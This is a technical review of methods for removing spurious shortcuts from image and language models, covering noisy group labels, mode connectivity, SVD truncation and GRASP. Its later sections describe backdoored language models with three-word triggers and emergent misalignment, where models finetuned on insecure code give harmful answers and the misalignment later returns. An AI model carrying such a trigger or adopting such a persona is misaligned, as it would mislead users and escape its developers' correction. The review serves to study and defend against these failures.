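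A few wrong group labels can undo most of the balancing, because the common groups are so much larger than the rare ones. Stromberg and colleagues derive the effect for two classes and a two-valued cue. If each rare group makes up a share π of the data and annotators get the cue wrong with probability p, the share that appears to belong to each rare group is

(1 − p)π + p(½ − π).

With π = 0.025 (ρ = 0.95) and p = 0.1, 7% of the examples are labeled as a given minority group, and only about a third of those belong to it. The table applies their formulas to a set balanced with these noisy labels.

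| Wrong cue labels | Genuine examples among those labelled rare | Cue is right in the "balanced" set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% | 58% |
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 32% | 84% |
| 20% | 17% | 91% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |

In the two-feature illustration, the cue is more reliable than the core feature when 20% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier trained on this set would follow the cue again. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with unlimited data, discarding common examples loses as much accuracy as upweighting rare ones. When half of the labels are wrong, neither method does better than ERM.

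Their experiments are largely consistent with this. On CelebA, RAD-UW did better than both group-labelled methods when 10% of the cue labels were wrong. On MultiNLI, it matched them at 5% and beat them at 10%. Noise had little effect on Waterbirds, where the retraining data were already balanced and random errors could not unbalance them. When the labels were correct, RAD-UW did only slightly worse than the group-labelled methods. But Stromberg and colleagues tuned every method on clean, group-labelled data, so their results support saving a small set of reliable labels for tuning rather than doing without labels altogether.

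Wrong class labels are a separate problem. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) points out that a high loss can come from a wrong label as well as from a misleading cue, and proposes using the model's uncertainty instead of its loss. DCWP, AFR and SELF's high-loss variants could therefore all give extra weight to mislabelled examples.

Correct class labels in the reference set also matter. POTER, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), weights training examples using a reference set of 599 Waterbirds images. When 30% of that set's class labels were wrong, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.5%.

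### Missing labels and cues nobody has named

Without any group labels, one can try to infer groups in the validation data. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) assigns validation images to clusters found in the training set and selects the model that does best on its worst cluster. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) also trains and validates without group labels. It reports results on five datasets that are better than those of other methods without group labels and close to those of methods that use group labels for validation.

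Inferred group labels can also track the wrong cue. The 2026 reproducibility study tested them on the Follicles dataset using SpRAy, a method that clusters maps of the image regions behind a network's predictions. With true cue labels, validation accuracy was only loosely related to test accuracy, but the best model in validation was also the best in testing. With SpRAy's labels, the relationship disappeared, and choosing a model by validation accuracy was little better than picking one at random. SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation.

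POTER also did well on Waterbirds without group labels, when it used the whole validation set as its reference and chose settings by average validation accuracy. Waterbirds is a favourable case because the backgrounds in its validation set are already balanced. A team that does not know the spurious cue in its data would usually have validation data with the same bias as its training data.

Correct labels for one cue do not protect against others. Le and colleagues applied DFR to their ResNet-18 with CelebA images balanced by gender, then measured worst-group accuracy by other attributes. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 78.1% for beard, which is closely tied to gender, but fell from 87.5% to 79.1% for age, by three points for nose size and by 1.6 points for pale skin. The retrained network was less accurate on older people without blond hair, and checking only the four gender groups would not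 have revealed this loss.

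## When finetuning on clean data leaves the bias in place: mechanistic mode connectivity

A team with few group labels might instead collect finetuning data in which the cue never appears, such as photographs of skin lesions without coloured patches. A network can't learn to use the cue from such data, but it can keep using the cue if it has already learned it. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023) that unpruned networks finetuned on such clean data often classify clean images well and still follow the cue when it reappears.

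### Barriers in the loss landscape

A network with a million weights is a point in a space with a million dimensions. The *loss landscape* assigns each point a height equal to the network's loss on a given dataset. Training moves the network downhill to a low point, called a minimizer. There are many minimizers, and networks at different minimizers can fit the same training data using different cues.

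To compare two networks with the same architecture, one can mix their weights in changing proportions, which traces a straight line from one point to the other. The networks are *linearly connected* if the loss stays low along the whole line. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the *loss barrier* between networks with weights θ_A and θ_B and similar losses:

max over t of L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)),

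where t runs from 0 to 1. The order of the neurons within a layer has no effect on what a network computes, so Lubana and colleagues also reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before drawing the line.

"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" calls a network *invariant* to a change in the input if the change does not raise its loss. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same changes. A network that recognizes birds by shape is invariant to a new background, while one that relies on the background is not, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar even if both classify every training image correctly.

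Lubana and colleagues conjecture that networks separated by a barrier must be mechanistically dissimilar. For finetuning, however, the converse matters more: if a finetuned network is still linearly connected to the biased original, does it still use the cue? Their proof addresses this converse, for a network with one hidden layer and features that predict the label perfectly. It has three steps:

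1. If the loss stays at zero along the line, matching neurons in the two networks must be active on exactly the same inputs.
2. Gradient descent makes a network rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label.
3. A feature with a more complicated decision boundary needs neurons that switch on and off in a different pattern.

Two networks that rely on features of different complexity therefore cannot be linearly connected. The proof does not cover features of equal complexity. Linear classifiers are an exception because their loss is convex, so there is never a barrier between a classifier that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background.

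The conjecture also needs an exception for rescaled copies of the same network. Multiplying one layer's weights by 100 and dividing the next layer's by 100 leaves the output of a simple network unchanged. Averaging the weights of the two versions gives factors of 50.5 and 0.505, so the output is about 25 times too large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the loss barrier between such copies can be unbounded, even after reordering neurons. Lubana and colleagues exclude symmetries of this kind and argue that ordinary training does not produce these copies.

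Other researchers' results are mixed. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found a similar pattern in language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models that relied on word overlap connected well to each other but poorly to models that had learned a more general rule. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that how well networks could be interpolated was only loosely related to how similar their predictions were. A barrier is therefore a useful hint about which cues a network uses, but putting the cue back into test images checks this more directly.

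### Putting the cue back

Lubana and colleagues inserted artificial cues into three image datasets:

- In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, the position of a box of 3 × 3 pixels indicates the class.
- In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the box's colour gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second.
- In Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 picture is joined to a picture of clothing, and the type of clothing indicates the class.

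Between 60% and 90% of the training images had the cue, which always indicated the correct class. The rest had no cue, so there were no bias-conflicting examples. A network could learn to classify by the box when it was present and by the object otherwise.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 of these images and kept 2,500 others without cues for finetuning. They finetuned all the weights with a medium learning rate (0.01) or a small one (0.001). Their standard training from scratch used 0.1. They also tried retraining only the last layer, and in some runs they then finetuned the whole network.

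Four tests then measured reliance on the box cue. The first three used images with no cue, the correct cue or a random cue. In the fourth, the researchers kept the cue but replaced the image with one from another class, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the cue's class. A network that ignores the cue should score about the same on the first three tests and about 10% on the fourth. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results when 80% of the training images had the cue.

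| Training on the 2,500 clean images | No box | Correct box | Random box | Picture swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network from scratch | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |
| All weights, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| All weights, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Last layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Last layer, then all weights | 64.4% | 63.8% | 18.8% | 48.0% |

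Finetuning with the small learning rate beat training from scratch by 22 points on images without boxes, but did 32 points worse on images with random boxes. Anyone choosing between the two networks on a clean validation set would therefore pick the one that fails badly when the boxes are misleading.

The test images need to include cues that conflict with the label, because adding only correct cues can also fail to reveal that a network relies on them. The network in the bottom row has nearly the same accuracy with a correct box as with none, but random boxes reduce its accuracy to 18.8%.

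Finetuning at a large learning rate made networks largely invariant to the cue, but their accuracy on clean images was often poor. Lubana and colleagues compare this to starting again from scratch. In a separate experiment with 100 epochs of finetuning, networks finetuned at small and medium rates generally stayed linearly connected to the original network and responded to the cue as it did. Those finetuned at a large rate were separated from the original by a barrier and ignored the cue.

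Surprisingly, finetuning at the medium rate worked better when more of the original training images had boxes. Accuracy with random boxes was 23.6% when 60% of the training images had a box and 49.6% when 90% did. One likely reason is that a network trained on many images without boxes already recognizes objects fairly well, so its loss on the clean images is low and finetuning changes it little. Lubana and colleagues explain the extreme case similarly. When every training image had a cue, the network had learned nothing about the objects and had to change to fit the clean data.

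Lubana and colleagues describe their last-layer baseline as a version of deep feature reweighting. However, these results are not evidence against that method, because Kirichenko and colleagues use group-balanced images that contain the cue.

### Why an absent cue is different from an uninformative one

The difference is easiest to see in a linear classifier trained with logistic loss. For an example with input x and label y (0 or 1), the gradient is

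(σ(w · x) − y) · x,

where w holds the weights and σ turns the score into a probability. If the input for the cue is zero in every finetuning example, the gradient for its weight is also zero, however wrong the predictions are. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* to explain why a bias can survive finetuning. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) state the same result in *LEVI*, crediting it to Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), whose *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* balances examples containing the cue across classes.

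In the two-feature illustration, finetuning on images without a background would leave the background's weight at 2.94. The classifier would score 90% on these clean images but still only 50% on an unbiased test. If the images had random backgrounds instead, the background would often indicate the wrong class, and the resulting errors would push its weight towards zero.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, does not help much. An unused weight would lose only about 1% of its size in 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, the momentum Lubana and colleagues usually used, and the decay of 10⁻⁴ they used for training from scratch.

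In a deep network, the gradient is not exactly zero, because the same filters may respond to both boxes and object edges. Finetuning on clean images can therefore change the network's response to boxes, but only as a side effect. This may be why a larger learning rate weakened the cue's effect.

Salman and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs after adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs, then adapted the networks to other image tasks. When the new training images had no squares, adding one to a test image still caused many errors. This effect was smaller after finetuning all the weights than after retraining only the last layer, but it remained. When squares appeared at random across the new classes, finetuning all the weights removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

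The same happened with natural cues. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which only the dogs appeared with people. After finetuning on photographs without people, a person in the photograph still affected the network's predictions. They also trained a network to predict age on CelebA images that were mostly of old men and young women. After finetuning on equal numbers of young and old women, it still associated men with old age.

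Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, but their finetuning sets always contained the cue. In one test, they finetuned a pretrained network on 1,024 CelebA images to detect bags under people's eyes. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, the false positive rate for women was 46 points lower than for men. Raising their share to 40% reduced the gap to 5 points, while the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the network ranks images, fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The first finetuning set was biased, so the 46-point gap did not come only from pretraining.

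The amount of finetuning data also mattered. Wang and Russakovsky compared a network pretrained to recognize gender with networks pretrained on less gendered tasks. The difference in bias disappeared with about 512 finetuning images when the task was to detect earrings, and with about 4,096 when it was to detect eye bags.

They suggest that Salman and colleagues found persistent bias because most layers were frozen. This can explain only some of the results, since bias also persisted when the team finetuned every layer on data without the cue. Persistence seems to depend both on which layers are trained and on whether the cue appears in the finetuning data.

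*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a case in which the cue still predicted the label in the finetuning data. One component of a chest X-ray model responded to text printed in the corner of the image, which was correlated with disease. It did so on 123 images before full finetuning and on 121 of them afterwards.

For skin lesions, this means that discarding every image with a patch is a poor way to build a finetuning set, because the set would then contain no malignant lesions with patches. Adding patches equally often to benign and malignant images would be better, if the added patches resemble real ones.

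### Tests on language models

The distinction also holds in language models with up to eight billion parameters. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models with *backdoors*, in which a sequence of three rare words triggers an unusual behaviour, such as switching to French. Further training on ordinary text without the triggers left the backdoors intact. But when 1% of the texts contained a trigger followed by their normal continuation, 20 training steps of 1,024 texts each suppressed the targeted backdoor (about 200 examples with the trigger).

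Training against one trigger sometimes disabled others that did not appear in the data. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the trigger for German also disabled the one for French, but removing the trigger for the sentence "My name is Bob" left the French one nearly unchanged. Training on one cue can therefore remove a related cue that is absent from the data, but it is hard to predict when this will work. Bouger and colleagues warn that all their triggers had the same form, which may have made this easier.

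### Connectivity-based finetuning

*Connectivity-based finetuning* (CBFT), the method of Lubana and colleagues, tries to move a network to a different minimizer, across a barrier from the biased one. It minimizes

L_CE + L_B + L_I/K,

where K is the number of classes. Each term has a different purpose:

1. L_CE is ordinary cross-entropy on the small clean set. It teaches the network to classify images without the cue.
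2. L_B creates the barrier. CBFT mixes the current weights θ with the original biased weights θ_C in a random proportion t, then measures the mixed network's loss on the original training data. The term is |1 − L((1 − t)θ + tθ_C)|, so it pushes this loss towards 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the correct class. Without this target, the network could raise the loss without limit.
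3. L_I makes the network's features less dependent on the cue. For each class, CBFT averages the last hidden layer's outputs on the original data and on the clean data, then penalizes the squared distance between the two averages. A box that shifts the outputs of every cat picture in the same direction also shifts their average, so the penalty discourages this shift.

Over 20 epochs, CBFT alternates between updates for the barrier and updates for the averages. It needs the original training data with class labels and a small set known to be free of the cue, but it doesn't need matched pairs of images with and without the cue.

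The next table compares CBFT with ordinary finetuning at the medium learning rate, again with the cue in 80% of the training images. It also includes results for CBFT with each of its two added terms removed in turn.

| Dataset and method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Picture swapped, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary finetuning | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CBFT | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |
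| CIFAR-10, CBFT without L_B | 71.6% | 89.9% | 66.3% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CBFT without L_I | 69.3% | 64.8% | 68.1% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary finetuning | 33.6% | 99.0% | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100, CBFT | 34.6% | 69.3% | 23.0% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CBFT without L_B | 34.6% | 99.9% | 11.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100, CBFT without L_I | 34.1% | 70.2% | 23.5% | 36.7% |
| Dominoes, ordinary finetuning | 74.1% | 95.7% | 41.7% | 61.3% |
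| Dominoes, CBFT | 70.8% | 69.7% | 65.9% | 11.9% |
| Dominoes, CBFT without L_B | 74.5% | 93.3% | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| Dominoes, CBFT without L_I | 71.3% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 6.9% |

On CIFAR-10, CBFT almost eliminates reliance on the box but lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, it only reduces that reliance. The correct cue still doubles accuracy, and a random cue lowers it by more than 11 points. Lubana and colleagues describe the resulting representations as "completely invariant" to the cues, which is too strong for CIFAR-100.

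The barrier term makes the network change which features it uses but does not determine how. Lubana and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on Dominoes without L_I to a reverse shortcut, which shifts predictions away from the class associated with the clothing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because random clothing is usually associated with a wrong class, and shifting predictions away from a wrong class should do little harm. Accuracy was nearly as low with random clothing, so any clothing picture seems to disrupt this network's predictions.

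The comparison also lacks an important baseline. CBFT uses images with the cue during finetuning, while the other methods use only clean ones. Lubana and colleagues could have pasted randomly placed boxes onto some of the 2,500 clean images and finetuned all the weights as usual. The results of Salman and colleagues suggest that this simpler approach might work about as well as CBFT. If so, CBFT would be most useful for cues that are hard to add to new images. Its published tests seem to be limited to small networks and artificial cues, so it is unclear how well it works on larger models or natural photographs.

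### Clean data and pruned networks

No published study seems to finetune a debiased subnetwork on data without the cue and then put the cue back. The gradient argument suggests that such data would not remove the remaining bias or strengthen it much. If a mask has already reduced the cue's influence below that of the core feature, finetuning on clean images could recover accuracy with less risk than finetuning on biased ones. In the variant of the illustration with two copies of the background feature, the surviving copy would keep its weight of 1.47 instead of growing to 2.94, and unbiased accuracy would stay at 90%.

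A subnetwork that still follows the cue after pruning would probably still follow it after finetuning on clean data. BISE's subnetwork, for example, still encoded the background colour, and finetuning on digits without coloured backgrounds would do little to remove that information.

Shared weights make the outcome harder to predict in a real network. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that finetuning a language model on clean task data strengthened its existing circuits without creating new ones, and also strengthened components that worked against the correct answer. Finetuning a subnetwork on clean images could similarly amplify what remains of a cue, even though doing so would not help classify those images.

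The order of pruning and finetuning may matter too. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that, in models finetuned with a small learning rate, pruning just 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original task and reduced it on the new one. Finetuning had apparently made a small change that hid the original abilities without removing them. If it hides a bias in the same way, pruning the network afterwards could bring the bias back, so the cue tests should come after the last change to the network.

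CBFT would need to be adjusted for a subnetwork, because pruning damage alone could create a barrier between the subnetwork and the original dense network. That barrier would satisfy L_B without reducing reliance on the cue. Keeping the mask fixed and using the subnetwork's weights from before finetuning as the reference would avoid this problem.

A useful first experiment would finetune copies of one BISE or FFW subnetwork on three datasets of equal size, one with no cue, one with a random cue and one with the original biased cue. Running all four of Lubana and colleagues' tests before and after finetuning, and doing the same for the dense network, would separate the effect of the data from that of the mask.

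## Keeping shortcuts out of language-model finetuning: GRASP and spectral truncation

Finetuning can also teach a network a shortcut that it did not use before. Two studies from 2026 test ways to undo or prevent this in language models. Both finetune an ordinary pretrained model, rather than a debiased subnetwork, on data that contain a shortcut. They therefore show how later finetuning can introduce a bias, but not whether a pruned bias comes back.

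In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) finetune as usual and then delete the smallest components of the weight change. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) find the largest component and block it while they finetune again. Both methods reduce the bias in their own tests, even though they remove opposite ends of the same decomposition.

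### Splitting a weight change into components

Finetuning turns a weight matrix W_base into W_ft. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes the difference ΔW = W_ft − W_base as a sum,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each component measures how far the input extends along vᵢ, multiplies that by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

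Suppose one layer of a toxicity classifier has an input for insults, an input for mentions of a group, and two outputs. Finetuning changes the outputs by

- output 1: 4 × insult + 1 × mention
- output 2: 4 × insult − 1 × mention

The insult column (4, 4) and the mention column (1, −1) are perpendicular, so each forms its own component, with σ₁ = √32 ≈ 5.66 for insults and σ₂ = √2 ≈ 1.41 for mentions. Deleting the smaller component removes the response to mentions and leaves the response to insults unchanged.

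If the columns were swapped, the same truncation would keep the shortcut and delete the task signal. If the layer had only the first output, ΔW would be the single row (4, 1). Its one component would contain both signals, so truncation could not separate them.

### Truncation after finetuning

Sun and Troitskii finetuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 1B. They then kept only the largest components of ΔW, the change in each weight matrix, and added them to the original weights without further training.

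The experiments used four datasets with natural shortcuts. In CivilComments, the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group. In the other three, it is word overlap between two texts. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing, and in FEVER whether evidence supports a claim. Bias is measured as the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, so the CivilComments results are not comparable with BISE's worst-group accuracy.

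For each model and dataset, Sun and Troitskii report the largest reduction in the gap with an accuracy loss of less than two points. The gap fell in all 12 cases, by 23% (Gemma on MNLI) to 68% (the smallest Qwen on CivilComments), and by more than 30% in 11 of them. Their abstract gives the best CivilComments result as "up to 5×", but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.

These results came from keeping 5% to 20% of the components, so the deleted "tail" was most of the update. The singular values also fell off slowly. In the layers that Sun and Troitskii examined, it took 73% to 78% of the components to cover 90% of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values). Keeping a fifth of them or fewer therefore deletes at least 30% of the energy.

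Truncation on this scale may work just by moving the model back towards its original weights, which never learned the shortcut. Two controls suggest that this is not the full explanation. When Sun and Troitskii kept the smallest components, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank. Keeping random components gave results in between, so it matters which components are kept. But they did not test multiplying the whole update by a constant below one, which would also move the model back. They acknowledge that a partial return to the original model may explain some of the reductions.

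A third control used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains an update with few components. LoRA models with 16 to 256 components per matrix had a smaller gap only when they also learned the task less well. Restricting the update from the start therefore did not have the same effect as truncating it afterwards.

Sun and Troitskii describe their method as label-free, and the truncation itself uses no group labels, but they chose how much to keep by measuring the gap on group-balanced data, which requires them. Someone without group labels could delete components until accuracy drops, but they do not report how well that rule works.

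### When there is only a shortcut to learn

Sun and Troitskii tested the limits of the method by adding a fixed marker to the start of every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones. In the test set, half of the negative reviews and half of the positive ones had the marker.

After finetuning, the smallest Qwen model scored about 51% on this test, with an 83-point gap between examples where the marker pointed to the right label and examples where it did not. That implies accuracies of about 92% and under 10%, respectively. Keeping only 5% of the components raised accuracy to 87% and cut the gap to 4 points. Before finetuning, the model had already scored 88% with almost no gap, so truncation helped only by undoing the finetuning.

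Sun and Troitskii predicted this outcome from their hypothesis that shortcuts lie in the tail when there is also a task to learn. The outcome is weak support for the hypothesis, because any method that shrinks the update to nothing would produce it too. The result at 20% retention is more informative. Keeping only the largest fifth of the components reduced the gap by only about 24%, so those components were enough to produce most of the shortcut. A dominant shortcut can evidently lie in the largest components, which is where GRASP searches for it.

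### How GRASP blocks a direction

GRASP, the method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, targets a different kind of shortcut. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model finetuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to how the training data were made. Another model wrote the code after being told to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would, so every example combined the task (writing insecure code) with a malicious persona. The shortcut is therefore a property shared by all the training answers rather than a cue in the input.

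GRASP has three steps:

1. Finetune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each matrix, save the directions u and v of the largest component of ΔW, and discard everything else from this run.
3. Restart from the pretrained model and finetune on the same data, replacing each gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

The last formula subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along the saved component, but deletes nothing from the pretrained weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prefer this to erasing the direction because the original model may use that direction for legitimate purposes.

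In the swapped version of the toxicity example, the largest component links mentions to both outputs equally. If a later gradient has a mention column of (3, 1), GRASP subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), so mentions can still affect the outputs, but not in the blocked pattern.

The AdamW optimizer rescales gradients after the projection, so some of the blocked component could return to the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this in the 196 matrices of one model. On average, the size of the blocked component relative to the whole update fell from 0.718 with ordinary finetuning to 0.015 with GRASP.

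### The two theorems and their assumptions

The theory splits each example's gradient into a shortcut part and a task part, and makes three assumptions:

- The shortcut part points in the same direction, u_S v_Sᵀ, in every example, and only its strength varies.
- The average task gradient μ_T is spread about evenly over r_T directions, as it might be for a task with many subtopics. Individual examples vary around it by a limited amount τ.
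- The shortcut's average strength ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ_T‖, the size of the average task gradient, and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The reasoning is that the pretrained model does not expect the persona to accompany the task, so learning the link takes large updates.

Theorem 1 then says that the largest component of ΔW is close to the shortcut's direction:

|u₁·u_S| |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N)).

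A value of 1 means a perfect match. When data is plentiful, the shortcut is five times as strong as the task gradient, and the task is spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92. When the shortcut and the task gradient are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the lower bound is zero, so no match is guaranteed.

According to Theorem 2, the projection removes nearly all of the shortcut from later gradients but at most about 1/√r_T of the average task gradient. That limit is about 20% when r_T is 25 directions and 50% when it is four.

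Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard an empty bound as a strength, because the theorem then doesn't imply that a shortcut has been found. But the algorithm would still block the largest component, even if that component encoded the task. The researchers suggest inspecting the component first, which requires someone to recognise what it encodes. Another weakness is that Theorem 2 assumes the shortcut keeps pushing in the original direction once that direction is blocked, so it doesn't cover cases where the model learns the shortcut another way.

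The evidence for the third assumption is also less clear than it seemed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite a control by Betley and colleagues in which users asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes, and no misalignment appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1. Misalignment was near zero on standard questions but 7.1% when the prompt mentioned teaching materials. With GPT-4o it was only 0.3%. The teaching version may therefore have hidden a persona in some models rather than prevented it.

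### GRASP on three datasets

The largest test used a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The task score is the share of held-out coding prompts on which the model wrote vulnerable code. A higher score is better because finetuning was meant to teach the model to write such code. The pretrained model scored 39.9%. Misalignment is measured on 800 answers, 100 to each of eight general questions. The labelled method uses the same projection as GRASP but finds the direction from answers that a judge model marked as aligned or misaligned.

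| Finetuning method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs, GRASP had removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the ordinary task score. With the labelled direction instead, misalignment came back in the second epoch. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model found new directions for the persona. It is unclear why GRASP avoided this for three epochs, and the table does not cover longer training.

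Gilligan-Lee and colleagues finetuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the second dataset, which had 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 22 answers in 800 to four. The model scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the style of the training advice with both GRASP and ordinary finetuning.

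The third dataset is closer to an ordinary biased training set, with 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary finetuning raised a score for right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, the score rose only to 0.397, just under half the increase. Financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary finetuning.

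However, the pretrained model scored 1.69 for quality, so finetuning made the financial answers worse with either method. Anything that weakened the finetuning would have improved both scores, much as truncation did with the marked film reviews, so this dataset provides little evidence about whether GRASP can separate a bias from a useful skill.

### Removing the shortcut during or after finetuning

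Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried removing the persona after finetuning. They took the direction from the same decomposition and erased it from the model's activations whenever the model ran. On the medical data, this reduced misalignment to 0.3%, slightly below GRASP's 0.5%. But the score for following the training style fell from 2.28 to 1.18, and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP. On the political data, erasing the direction did worse than GRASP on both measures.

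Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found the same pattern with another method. They identified 20 internal features that control misalignment and penalized any increase in them during finetuning. Across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average and lowered performance on the training task by about 4%. Steering the model away from misalignment after finetuning gave a worse trade-off.

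In both comparisons, prevention worked better than editing activations in a finished model. Neither comparison included truncation, which edits the weights, and no study seems to compare GRASP with truncation on the same data. Truncation needs only the weights from before and after finetuning, whereas GRASP needs the training data and a second run. Unlike connectivity-based finetuning, GRASP does not need a clean set.

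### Largest or smallest components

The two methods make incompatible assumptions about the update. GRASP requires the shortcut to dominate it, with the task spread over many weaker components, while truncation requires the task to dominate. In Sun and Troitskii's control on CivilComments, deleting the largest components destroyed accuracy before it removed the bias, which suggests that GRASP would do badly on that dataset. Truncation would probably fail on the insecure-code model, since it would keep the component that holds the persona.

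The type of finetuning may explain part of the difference. In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' LoRA updates for the medical and political data, the largest component held 60% to 63% of the variance, whereas the energy in Sun and Troitskii's full updates was spread across many components. The strength of the shortcut probably matters too. The persona was present in every insecure-code example, and the marker in the film reviews predicted the label perfectly. Both shortcuts appeared among the largest components, even though the film-review model was fully finetuned. The group mentions in CivilComments are a much weaker cue.

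David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, provide independent evidence about LoRA updates, but they used corrupted data instead of a spurious cue. They trained models on mathematics problems paired with the correct final answer but the worked reasoning for a different problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the GSM8K test fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they tested ranges of the update's components separately, the largest components were harmful, the middle ones were useful and the smallest had almost no effect.

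That supports GRASP's choice of target, but the problem with the largest component was evidently in large part its magnitude. On its own at full precision, the component gave 39.6% accuracy. When David and colleagues stored it with one bit per value, accuracy was 81.4%, and most of that gain came from reducing its magnitude. Plain rescaling is therefore an important control that both main studies lack.

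Neither method can work if the shortcut and the task share a component, as in the single-output example. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a related problem with early stopping. Stopping early usually avoided emergent misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance, but it worked less well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. GRASP's result on medical data suggests that two things a model learns at the same time can still occupy different directions.

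### Does the removed behaviour return?

No published study seems to have finetuned a model again without protection after treating it with GRASP or truncation. In the closest test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training with the BLOCK-EM penalty for more epochs, and misalignment gradually returned even when the penalty was strong.

The penalty applied at the 20th of 32 layers. To find out why misalignment returned, they froze the later layers, and it still returned, so changes in those layers were not necessary. Replacing the 20th layer's activations with the original model's eliminated the misalignment. A new search found other features at that layer that could produce misalignment, and penalizing those as well kept the misalignment rate lower. The model had apparently learned the same behaviour through features that the penalty did not cover. GRASP also fixes its blocked directions in advance,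 so it could have the same weakness in longer training.

Further training on good data does not reliably prevent a relapse either. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, finetuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to resist the second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

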